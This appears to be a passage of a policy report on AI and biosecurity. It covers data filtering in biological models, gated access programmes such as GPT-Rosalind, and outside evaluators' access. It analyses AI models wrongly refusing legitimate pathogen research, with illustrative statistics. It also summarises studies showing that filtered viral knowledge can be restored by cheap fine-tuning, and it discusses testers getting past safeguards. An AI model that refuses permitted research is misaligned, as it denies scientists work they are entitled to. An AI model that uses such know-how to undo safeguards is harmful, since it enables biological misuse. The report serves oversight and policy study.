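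But they had not needed to spend that money, because their attack used a collection of papers that WMDP's creators had assembled to help other researchers remove dangerous knowledge from models. The creators ask people to register before downloading it, and the papers are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. A company's private collection might be more dangerous, and whoever stole it would know what the filter removes and have the material to undo the filtering.

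### The Evo models and their missing viruses

Filtering training data has mattered most for AI models that specialise in biology. These models learn from sequences of letters representing DNA or proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sentences, and can predict a mutation's effects or propose new sequences. Their developers often publish the weights, so people can run the models without going through filters on a company's servers.

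The developers of the Evo models left viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. They said they did not want an openly shared model to spread the ability to design viruses that make people sick. For the open version of ESM3, a protein model, the developers removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In both cases, the models did noticeably worse on tasks involving the missing viruses.

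Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether someone could reverse the Evo exclusion. They further trained a mid-sized version of Evo 2 on public sequences from viruses that infect humans, then tested it on viruses it had not seen. The altered model scored about 0.6 on a prediction task where guessing scores 0.5 and a specialised tool scores 0.8. The original model did no better than guessing. The altered model also predicted the sequences of unseen viruses a little better than the original, but not significantly better than a comparison model trained on viruses that infect bacteria.

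The recovery was therefore real but small, and the specialised tool was already available. Black and colleagues also tested only the model's predictions, not the new sequences it could generate. They removed some details of their method from the paper and offered the code only on reasonable request.

Their study did not include a version of Evo 2 trained on the viruses, so it could not show how much of the lost ability had returned. Measuring that required matching models trained with and without the viruses. Maiwald's team, from the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio, Oxford and elsewhere, trained such models in a study that appeared in October 2026. They used the design of ESM-2, a popular open protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The strictest of their data filters removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the loosest removed only proteins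 from viruses that infect humans.

In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein, and the researchers scored the predicted ranking against laboratory measurements, with 1 being a perfect match. The table gives the improvement from the smallest model to the largest, with a filter that removed all viruses.

| Proteins tested | Gain without filtering | Gain with filtering |
|---|---|---|
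| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Greater size thus improved the filtered models nearly as much as the unfiltered ones on ordinary proteins, but only about a third as much on viral proteins. The filter became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. But most of the loss was on retroviruses (the family that includes HIV), which the unfiltered models had learned best. On some other viral families, the filter made almost no difference to the results of the mutation test.

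Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. Bigger models cost more to restore, and the researchers thought the expense might eventually become an obstacle. But the model would have to be very large. Even if the cost rose with the square of a model's size, restoring one with 40 billion parameters, as many as the largest Evo 2, would cost about $14,000. This estimate is rough because Evo 2 is a different kind of model.

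Filtering removes one subject from a model's training data but leaves the model's general skill intact. A filtered model has already learned how proteins work from millions of other examples, so it has relatively little left to learn about viral ones, and an attacker who wants to teach it about them can skip most of the expensive training.

The estimate leaves out the cost of finding the data, which is low because most of these sequences are public. It also assumes some skill in training models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists helping people remove safeguards from open biological models as one way that general language models add to the danger. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

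Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and for less time than the original ESM-2, so the true effects may be larger. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Citing Bostrom, they acknowledged that their main conclusion could be an information hazard, and they withheld the models, the filtered data and the code for the extra training. They published anyway because the findings show that other safeguards are needed, such as controls on access to models or data, and give researchers a reason to develop more robust ones.

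### How few biological tools have safeguards

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, examined 1,196 models, nearly all of them released since September 2024, and found documented safeguards for 3.2%. More than half of the models with safeguards were general language models from the leading companies. Epoch AI found safeguards on 95% of these companies' general language models and on 1.4% of all other models. Only 2.5% of the 1,196 models had a documented risk assessment before release.

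These percentages work out to about 17 specialised biological models with any safeguard, about six of which had filtered training data. Many of the others may not need a safeguard. A program that predicts whether a drug will bind to a human protein, for example, may pose little danger, so the low overall rate doesn't prove that developers were careless.

A separate survey in Chan and colleagues' review gives more reason for concern. Of the tools its assessors judged potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. They found no relationship between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could obtain it, so developers were evidently not holding back the riskier tools.

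Universities make most of these models, and a small academic group is unlikely to pay a weapons specialist $300,000 a year. The dispute over hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore concerned the companies that already had the most safeguards. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios in February 2026 that developers had no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some made their best guess and voluntarily left out viral data.

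### Biosecurity data levels

Pannu and others proposed controlling the data itself, since anyone with the missing data can undo a filter. More than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea at a conference marking fifty years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into five "biosecurity data levels", based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

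| Level | Typical data | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | The provider manages and logs access |
| 2 | Measurements of traits such as the range of species a virus can infect, for families that could cause animal pandemics | The provider verifies the user's identity |
| 3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | The provider approves the particular use |
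| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than natural viruses, from families that could cause human pandemics | The provider screens the user in advance |

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Medical researchers already study patients' records this way, for instance through OpenSAFELY in England. The weights of any AI model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay within the environment. Providers could also plant decoys, such as a realistic record of a protein that could not exist, and investigate anyone who opened one.

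Under one proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. Unlike the 2012 policy on dual-use research, the rules would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposed similar tiers for the tools themselves.

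Maiwald's results support part of the plan. A model trained without data on a particular viral family did poorly on that family but roughly as well as before on the others, so restricting one family's data could limit what models learn about it without making them much worse on the rest. Narrow restrictions also achieved much of the benefit of broad ones. For a 650-million-parameter model, removing all viral proteins and their relatives took out 42 times as many entries as removing those from human viruses alone, but had only 1.6 times the effect.

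However, the proposal applies only to new data. The viral sequences that Black and Maiwald used to reverse the filters are already public, and no board could recall them. The proposal assumes that dangerous abilities will depend more on laboratory measurements linking a virus's genes to its behaviour, many of which nobody has made yet. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if sequences turned out to be enough.

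### The open-science objections

Biologists share data freely so that other laboratories can check a result, combine it with their own or find new uses for it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science* arguing for these restrictions to a wider audience, accepted that open data has generally served science and society well. Its proposal covers a narrow set of pathogen data, about 1% of biological data according to *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Pannu. Pannu said legitimate researchers should still have access to such data, but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously.

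The remaining 1% may be what vaccine researchers need most. Black and colleagues noted that a model with little understanding of viruses is also less useful for designing vaccines, particularly in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a March 2026 blog post from the University of Virginia, asked how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak, though its author admired the proposal.

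Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and proposed lifting the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. This would have helped once officials recognised the new coronavirus as a serious threat. The hardest period comes earlier, when a hospital has a few unexplained cases and outside scientists might identify the cause if they could see the data. Under the proposed levels, the virus's genome alone would need only managed access, so a well-run database could release it quickly. Measurements of how the virus spreads or evades immunity would stay at level 3 or above until somebody declared an exemption.

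Delay is a problem in ordinary times too. The US National Institutes of Health committees that protect people's genetic data can take months to decide on a request for access. Scientists have complained that some decisions are arbitrary, and they usually have nowhere to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues cite this record as the reason for the deadlines and appeals they propose. A new board's ability to meet its deadlines would depend on staff and funding, which Congress has not provided.

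Secure computers powerful enough to train AI models are also expensive. A rich university could build one, but the expense might lead a small laboratory to avoid this research. Under the proposal, Congress would pay for a shared system. Every country with major biological laboratories would also need to adopt similar rules, because one open database abroad would defeat the restrictions elsewhere. The proposal's supporters expect countries to cooperate out of self-interest, but countries that supply virus samples may resent asking a foreign board for permission to study the results, as officials feared during the H5N1 dispute.

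One reply to the objection is that restricting a small amount of data might keep more models open. Developers can publish a filtered model's weights with less worry if the data needed to undo the filter are hard to get. This works only if the filter removed something that public data cannot restore, which was not true of the models that Maiwald and colleagues tested.

### A third party holds the data

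Researchers at Microsoft have tried controlled access on a smaller scale. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for anything dangerous. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) examines how well this software handles proteins that AI has redesigned, and how to improve it. Other scientists needed the details to check the work and build better screening, but the same details could help someone evade screening.

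*Science* published the paper in October 2025 without the sensitive data. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the data and vets researchers who apply for it. American officials had tried to set up a similar channel for the H5N1 papers but failed to do so in time. Microsoft's team arranged its channel before publication, and no country's disease surveillance depended on getting the data quickly.

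Because a third party decides who gets access, Wittmann and colleagues also cannot turn away a critic who wants to check their work. The custodian still has to judge strangers' intentions, and an approved applicant could leak their copy. Epoch AI decides for itself who gets access. It publishes its database of biological models but removes the details of their safeguards, because those details would show an attacker which models are easiest to misuse. Researchers with a legitimate interest can request the details by email.

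## Vetted scientists and models with fewer restrictions, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it was the first model the company treated as highly capable in biology, and the company switched on stronger safeguards with it. Such safeguards depend mainly on how a request is worded, and scientists who study dangerous organisms ask questions that sound dangerous. By June 2026 OpenAI was offering selected organisations a model it had trained to refuse less.

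### Why refusals stop legitimate research

To weaken a virus for a vaccine, a researcher has to know which of its features make people ill. Someone developing an antidote needs to know how a toxin acts on the body and how much of it does harm, which is information a poisoner would also want.

EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper on AI models that design proteins and other biological parts, assesses each proposed safeguard by how much it would reduce risk and how much it would hinder beneficial research, such as work on vaccines, hardier crops and personalised medicine. The paper covers specialised tools, but a chatbot that refuses to discuss a pathogen hinders research in a similar way.

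There are few good measurements of how often models refuse legitimate scientific requests. SecureBio's BioTIER test includes harmless biology questions alongside hazardous ones, so it can measure how often a model refuses the harmless ones. The high refusal rates on some of SecureBio's other test sets probably overstate what an ordinary biologist would experience, because SecureBio wrote those questions to probe worrying knowledge. OpenAI's published comparison of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its model for vetted scientists, with the ordinary GPT-5.5 covers how well each performs but not how often each refuses legitimate requests.

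A model could have a low average rate of wrongful refusals and still refuse most of the harmless questions from a small group of scientists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the scientists who use a model work on pathogens, and that the model refuses 60% of their harmless questions and none of anyone else's. If all the scientists ask harmless questions equally often, the overall wrongful refusal rate is 0.6%. The developer could reasonably be satisfied with that rate even though the pathogen researchers would have stopped using the model.

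Refusals also do more damage as scientists give models longer tasks. If a model has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing each step, independent of the other steps, it has about a one in three chance of stopping somewhere in a 40-step analysis.

### From checking questions to checking people

Better filters would help, but a developer can also restrict access to users it has checked. Suppose a filter catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 about some toxin is malicious, the filter blocks about 526 harmless requests for every malicious one it stops. Among laboratories the developer has checked, perhaps one request in a million is malicious. The same filter, with the same error rates, would then block about 52,600 harmless requests for every malicious one.

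This argument for relaxing the filter for vetted users has a gap, because malicious users who pass vetting may also be more capable of causing harm. A malicious employee of a pathogen laboratory, for example, already has equipment and practical skill that most people lack. If vetting makes malicious users a hundred times rarer, but each one who gets through is a hundred times more dangerous, the expected harm per user is unchanged. Vetting therefore has to be good at catching malicious people with the best credentials.

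### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI launched a trial of GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology, drug discovery and medicine, in April 2026. At first only qualified business customers in the United States could apply. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI extended the trial to eligible organisations worldwide when it released the 5.5 version on 3 June, and ended it in September. In *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, OpenAI also offered a workspace that it ran itself to qualified organisations without an Enterprise account.

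OpenAI later added other routes to access. On 29 May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors developers of defensive tools. On 15 October it introduced a plan for universities in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. By late 2026, how a scientist could get access depended mostly on her employer.

| Route | Who can apply | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Organisations worldwide with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Published prices since 5 October 2026 |
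| Rosalind Academic Plan | Academic laboratories at US universities | Sponsored access |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide that build defensive tools | Free use through OpenAI's programming interface |
| Government | Selected US and allied bodies with public health or biodefence missions | Access for approved work |

A subscription alone does not give access through any of these routes. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* warns customers that buying a subscription or joining a workspace does not automatically unlock the model.

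### What OpenAI checks

OpenAI requires applicants to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, to have strong governance and safety oversight, and to be able to keep the model within a secure, well-managed environment. OpenAI said in June that its staff review an organisation's mission, its intended use of the model, how it governs its research and whether it can control access. They also verify that a non-government applicant is a real business and run compliance checks on it.

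The organisation then decides which of its employees may use the model. It must limit access to people with a legitimate need, train them, give them no more access than their work requires, guard against misuse by insiders and close accounts that are no longer needed. OpenAI checks the employer and leaves much of the judgement about individuals to it, whereas the US government investigates each person before granting a nuclear clearance. A drug company with a security department may do this well, but a ten-person start-up probably has nobody assigned to it.

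### What OpenAI relaxes and what it keeps

OpenAI made the June model by training GPT-5.5 further on life sciences data. The new model refuses fewer sophisticated biology questions and has no real-time blocking, but it still refuses weapons requests and every request about attacking computers that GPT-5.5 refuses.

After approving a user, OpenAI monitors for signs of weapons work, unauthorised access or use that doesn't fit the approved purpose. It draws on automatic classifiers, patterns in an account's or organisation's activity, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. If something looks wrong, it can question the customer, demand better security, or narrow or revoke access. This monitoring detects misuse rather than preventing it, so the user may already have the answer by the time OpenAI acts. The June system card gives no figures for how many applicants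 OpenAI had rejected, how many accounts it had closed or how quickly it notices misuse, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the process is.

The extra biology training brought modest gains. In a test on real laboratory procedures, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. In medicinal chemistry the scores were 27.5% and 25.1%, and in genomics 21.6% and 20.4%. OpenAI wrote all of these tests. They measure what the model can do, so they are of little use for estimating how much time a scientist saves when the model refuses fewer requests.

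OpenAI also chose not to train the June model specifically on virology, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did worse than ordinary GPT-5.5 on the virology troubleshooting test. This makes a stolen account less valuable. It also means that vaccine researchers, who have some of the strongest complaints about refusals, got a model that refused less but was no better at virology.

OpenAI released the successor model on 30 October with its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). The addendum again lists trust-based access as the first safeguard, followed by a section on the model's behaviour and system safeguards. OpenAI also added tests that involve viruses more directly, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells and one on a virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA. A company that relies on vetting needs to know how much its customers could do with the model if the vetting failed, and the June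 tests provided less of that information.

### Rosalind Biodefense

The first organisations in the biodefence programme do varied kinds of "defensive" work. Fourth Eon Biosecurity helps DNA manufacturers spot dangerous orders by working out what a sequence would do, even if the design is new. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to speed it up in epidemics, including the Ebola outbreak under way in May 2026. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to use the model to screen altered enzymes for treatments and to characterise emerging biological threats.

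Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which ran the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, is also taking part. It combines AI with simulations and laboratory tests to find treatments for new biological threats. In the first week, Shankar Sundaram, who directs the work, said only that the efforts "may help strengthen" the scientific basis for biodefence. The announcement contains no results from any of the partners.

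Some of these projects need a less restricted model more than others. Someone who screens DNA orders has to discuss what makes a sequence dangerous, and a public model may well refuse to do that. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* also invites work on epidemiological modelling, disease surveillance and measures other than drugs, such as masks or clean air. Public models should refuse few questions about ventilation, for example, so the main benefit for those teams may be that the model is free.

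### Anthropic's single model

Anthropic sorted its users differently in November 2026, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced two products with the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos.

Biologists approved for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 get a model that differs from GPT-5.5 in both training and safeguards, while those approved for Mythos get the same model that the public uses as Fable, under different restrictions. Sharing a model makes it easier, at least in principle, to measure how much the public restrictions hinder harmless work. If Mythos answered 95 of 100 harmless questions from a toxin laboratory and Fable answered 60, the safeguards would account for nearly all of the difference. A similar gap between GPT-Rosalind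 and GPT-5.5 could come from the extra training.

Anthropic's public model, Fable, already has the ability that the company reserves for approved organisations, so anyone who gets past its safeguards can use that ability without applying. OpenAI has nearly the same problem, since GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was built from GPT-5.5 and has only somewhat more knowledge. At both companies, vetting mainly spares honest users from the safeguards, and keeping dangerous help from everyone else still depends on the public model's refusals and filters.

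### Should defenders have better tools than attackers?

OpenAI argues that AI should give a real advantage to the people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. An attacker whose request is refused can lie about his purpose, try to get around the safeguards, or download an open model and remove its refusals. A public health laboratory will usually do none of these, so strict rules can leave it with a weaker tool than the attacker has. Defenders also have more to do. An attacker needs one pathogen, while a vaccine programme has to find a candidate, then test, manufacture and distribute it. Any time a model saves in that work could matter in an epidemic.

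The argument assumes that attackers get around the safeguards. Some will, but the safeguards restrict novices who cannot as much as they restrict the laboratory, and companies worried most about novices. The argument also assumes that only defenders have the less restricted model. If approved accounts leak freely, both sides gain equally, and in biology that may favour the attacker, because vaccines take longer to produce than outbreaks take to spread.

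Settling the matter would take evidence that vetted users achieve something they could not have done with the public model. In May and June 2026, OpenAI based its case on test scores and partners' hopes. That is enough to justify a trial. A careful programme would record which requests the public model had refused and what the scientists did with the less restricted model's answers.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

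A thief who takes over an approved scientist's account gains the scientist's permissions. The damage depends on how many accounts there are and how long a theft goes unnoticed. Suppose a programme has 10,000 users, thieves take over 1% of the accounts each year, and the company takes ten days to notice each theft. On average, about 2.7 stolen accounts are in use at any moment (10,000 × 0.01 × 10/365). If the company notices within a day, the average falls to about 0.3.

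A user can still ask many questions in ten days, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no filter to block the answers as they appear. Only the model's own refusals can prevent it from answering. SecureBio argued in its December 2026 report on GPT-6.2 Astra that such refusals remain important because developers may disable their filters for trusted access.

Misuse by an insider is harder to detect than misuse of a stolen account. Questions about toxins stand out when they come from a cancer researcher's stolen account, but not when they come from a toxin researcher, whatever she intends. The best-known suspected case of insider misuse is the 2001 anthrax letters. In 2010 the US Justice Department closed its investigation, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's own biodefence laboratory, had sent them. Ivins had died before he could be tried, and a National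 Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the department was right, the sender had a legitimate mission, a credible use and an employer with tight security, which are the things OpenAI looks for.

One reply is that such a person needs little help from a chatbot. OpenAI's 2024 trial found no statistically significant benefit for biologists who used GPT-4 without refusals. But current models know far more, and a specialist in one organism may want help with a neighbouring field in which she is nearly a beginner. Logs could at least help investigators afterwards, and they may deter an employee who knows that both her employer and OpenAI can review her questions.

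### Who decides who counts as a scientist

According to OpenAI's *Request access*, a member of staff reviews each application, and an organisation that fails may become eligible later. OpenAI earns money from the customers it approves but would be blamed if one of them caused a disaster. These incentives conflict, and there is no reason to think they balance. Even an unprejudiced reviewer would find it easier to turn down an unknown laboratory, which brings in little money and takes longer to check, than a large drug company, which is lucrative and looks safe.

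Governments could decide who gets access instead of companies, as the American government did for cybersecurity in June 2026. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. Officials answer to voters and can see intelligence that companies can't. But the same administration had broken with Anthropic over military use four months earlier, so scientists might not consider its list of approved customers any fairer than a company's. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted an independent body to hear appeals over access to pathogen data. A similar body would suit access to models, since companies would still make the first decision and rejected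 applicants could appeal.

### Small laboratories and poorer countries

An applicant's location no longer formally bars access to GPT-Rosalind, but the conditions favour rich institutions. An applicant needs strong governance, security fit for a large business and administrators who can assign each user a role. A university in the United States can apply for sponsored access under the academic plan, but a comparable laboratory in Kampala or Dhaka would have to pay or qualify as a biodefence project.

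In November 2026 OpenAI expanded a separate programme to give up to 200,000 researchers worldwide free access to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* promised 50,000 new grants on a first-come, first-served basis, each covering a researcher and up to two collaborators. The programme reaches far more people than GPT-Rosalind is likely to. But it gives them ChatGPT Plus, an ordinary subscription, so a virologist among them still meets the refusals that the vetted programme exists to avoid.

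There is a safety argument for setting demanding access requirements for small laboratories. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, points out that AI lets more people attempt ambitious experiments, including hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories at the margins of the usual safety systems. Most of them mean no harm, but they may have accidents. Checking an applicant's safety oversight, which OpenAI does ask about, might reduce that risk, but checking its intentions does not.

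Excluding a weak laboratory doesn't make it safer, though, because it can carry on using public models and open tools without anyone having reviewed its procedures. Helping it meet the standard would do more. NTI argued in January 2026 that a supervised online service can widen access to biological AI tools, since scientists don't need to run the models themselves. It also wanted funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. OpenAI's managed workspace similarly makes access easier for small institutes, which don't need to set up their own Enterprise accounts.

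### GovAI's report on European oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply, and the EU AI Office oversees them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and colleagues, found in October 2026 that the rules give companies considerable discretion over how they test for biological risk and what they tell the Office. Companies use different methods and baselines, so regulators struggle to compare their results, and the Office has little information about how companies respond to worrying findings.

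They also found that evaluations concentrate on the ordinary public release, while trusted access programmes get "less consistent attention". That is a serious gap, because companies remove safeguards for those programmes. A test showing that the public version of a model blocks nearly all dangerous requests does not show how a version without that blocking would respond.

OpenAI's June system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is better than usual because it covers a trusted access release and reports capability tests for it. But it describes the vetting and monitoring without reporting tests of either. To find out whether they work, OpenAI could ask an outside tester to apply for access as an invented company, or have an approved user behave suspiciously and measure how long staff take to notice.

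GovAI gave priority to five of the report's nine recommendations. One was to evaluate the biological risks of trusted access deployments. GovAI also recommended that companies set up procedures for monitoring a model after release, passing concerns to the right people and reporting incidents. Companies should report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse, and they should report uplift in a standard format. They should also state in advance how they will respond when a model reaches a given level of ability, which would make it harder to relax their standards once a product is ready.

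Reporting on safeguards will be difficult until people agree on how to test them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* noted in June that there was no accepted way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models and deployments. Some of the October recommendations also require the AI Office to issue guidance or revise the code. The recommendations would let a regulator see how much risk a company accepts when it grants access, but they would not settle who deserves that access.

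### Why vetting is easier than it was in 2012

In 2012, American officials tried to share the H5N1 details selectively, and they had only a few months to satisfy flu laboratories worldwide at once. A scientist left off their list would have had no other source for the withheld details.

OpenAI could begin with American companies in April, expand to other countries in June and add university laboratories in October, adjusting the rules as it went. Anyone it turned away could still use the public model. OpenAI also owned the model it was sharing and already had contracts, logins and billing for its business customers.

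The biggest difference is structured access. Every question to GPT-Rosalind passes through a service that OpenAI can monitor and withdraw, whereas nobody would have known if a virologist had copied the missing pages of Fouchier's paper. OpenAI can therefore approve a doubtful applicant for a narrow purpose and watch how they use the model. Officials who could only send or withhold a document did not have that option.

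Structured access leaves open which countries' scientists have a legitimate need, the question that troubled participants at the World Health Organization's meeting in Geneva. The question has come up again with OpenAI's government route, which is open to American agencies and "allied partners". The next dangerous flu virus may well emerge in a country outside that group, and that country's health ministry would be the first to need the help.

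## Outside evaluators and models without safeguards, 2023 to 2026

An outside evaluator needs a less restricted model to find out whether it can produce dangerous answers, unlike a toxin researcher, who applies for one because she needs the answers. OpenAI has supported independent testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. By late 2026, evaluators, legislators and AI companies were arguing in public about the terms of such testing.

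### What a refusal hides

Suppose an evaluator asks a public model 100 questions about dangerous biology, and the model gets 30 right, gets 10 wrong and refuses the other 60. Its true score could be anywhere from 30%, if it would have failed every question it refused, to 90%, if it would have got them all right. In general, a model that answers a share *c* of the questions correctly and refuses a share *r* has a true score between *c* and *c* + *r*. Asking 10,000 questions instead of 100 does not narrow that range.

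The evaluator can try to talk the model out of refusing, but then her result partly measures how persuasive she is. If she fails, someone more skilled might still succeed. Charnock and colleagues add that public services limit how many questions a user can send, sometimes to fewer than a statistically sound test requires. An evaluator who has to wait for the public version can find a dangerous ability only after customers have it.

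A variant that rarely refuses shrinks the range to almost nothing, but the lack of refusals also makes it risky to lend. A thief who takes over the evaluator's account doesn't have to get past the refusals and filters that apply to an ordinary customer's account. Apart from the weights themselves, a company can lend few things that could do as much harm if misused.

Attackers have already targeted evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, it saw attackers systematically probe its systems and try unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information, and it increased its spending on security. The stolen key worked only for public models,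 but a key to an unsafeguarded variant would have given the thieves a model that answered dangerous questions until somebody noticed and cancelled the key.

### What researchers asked for in 2023

Before 2023, nobody had worked out in much detail what access outside researchers needed. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager counted the kinds of access that published safety research had relied on and interviewed AI researchers about their work. They sorted access into five categories: sending a model text and reading its output, training it further, inspecting its internal calculations, changing those calculations, and seeing background material such as the training data.

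Researchers said they had dropped some projects because they could not get suitable access, particularly projects on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Others could run their experiments but could not explain the results, because the developer had not said how it built the model.

Evaluators were better off because most tests of what a model can do required only asking it questions and reading its answers, preferably after giving it some extra training for the task. The researchers expected tests to require more than this as evaluators learned to study a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, though they disagreed about how soon such methods would be reliable.

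Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a "research API", a separate service for trusted researchers. It would keep old versions of a model available, so that a developer's update could not disrupt a study partway through. Researchers could also see the probabilities behind each answer. A model that picks the right option with 51% confidence over a wrong one at 49% is close to guessing, but it gets the same mark as a model that picks the right option with 99% confidence. The service would also let researchers train the model further and compare related versions, including ones the developer had fine-tuned differently. An evaluator could use such a comparison to separate what a model knows from what its developer has trained it to decline.

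They wanted these features at least for "sufficiently trusted" researchers on sufficiently relevant projects, with strong security around the service. Bostrom set a similar condition in 2016, when he wanted developers to admit outsiders without disclosing too much. Under either condition, it is hard to decide who qualifies.

### Testing without an invitation

Many people who find flaws in AI systems use ordinary accounts and never apply to be evaluators. Companies' terms of use generally forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which gives companies a reason to close these researchers' accounts and possibly grounds to sue.

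In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow the rules for reporting what they find. Companies would also promise not to suspend these people's accounts, perhaps with universities or another independent body vouching for the testers. More than 100 researchers and other supporters signed an open letter calling for these protections. Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' own programmes for researchers were no substitute, because a company can favour the researchers it likes.

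The idea came from computer security, where many firms promise not to take legal action against researchers who report flaws responsibly. Supporters also asked the US Copyright Office to exempt researchers testing generative AI from a law against breaking digital locks. The Office refused in October 2024, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

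These safe harbour promises are hard to apply to weapons knowledge. A tester can publish a chatbot's racially biased answer without doing much harm, but a tester who gets a correct answer about a pathogen now has that information, and the company cannot tell from the conversation whether she meant to report it. If the safe harbour depends on good faith, the company can apply it only afterwards, once she has reported the flaw or failed to. There is a case for asking people to register before they test weapons questions, although this would bring back some of the gatekeeping that the proposal was meant to avoid. Even a generous safe harbour would also not give testers a model without the public version's refusals.

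### Three levels of access

In January 2026, evaluators could still often only question a model and read its answers, with little technical information and a few days to work. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary so that companies, evaluators and regulators could describe what access an evaluator had received. They separated access to the model, information about it and time to do the work, then combined the first two into three levels.

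| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers ("black-box") | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Some internal values, such as the probabilities behind each answer ("grey-box") | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Internal calculations and further training ("white-box") | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

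Besides helping evaluators find more, wider access should reduce false alarms, because an evaluator with more time can rerun a test before reporting a danger. It should also make results easier to believe, because the company has less control over which runs the public hears about.

The levels are less helpful for judging how much dangerous weapons knowledge an evaluator could obtain. They rank access by how much of a model's internals the evaluator sees, which matters most to a company protecting its trade secrets. Black-box access can include a variant of the model with no refusals or filters. An evaluator with that variant may collect more hazardous material than one who inspects the internals of the public model.

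Charnock and colleagues borrowed most of the protections they proposed from industries that already admit auditors. A company can divide sensitive duties among several people, give each evaluator only the information the role requires, and send documents encrypted or show them in a supervised reading room. It can also let evaluators run some deeper analyses through its own service, as Shevlane had suggested. More ambitious tools, such as secure hardware that lets two parties compute together while each keeps its data private, were still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

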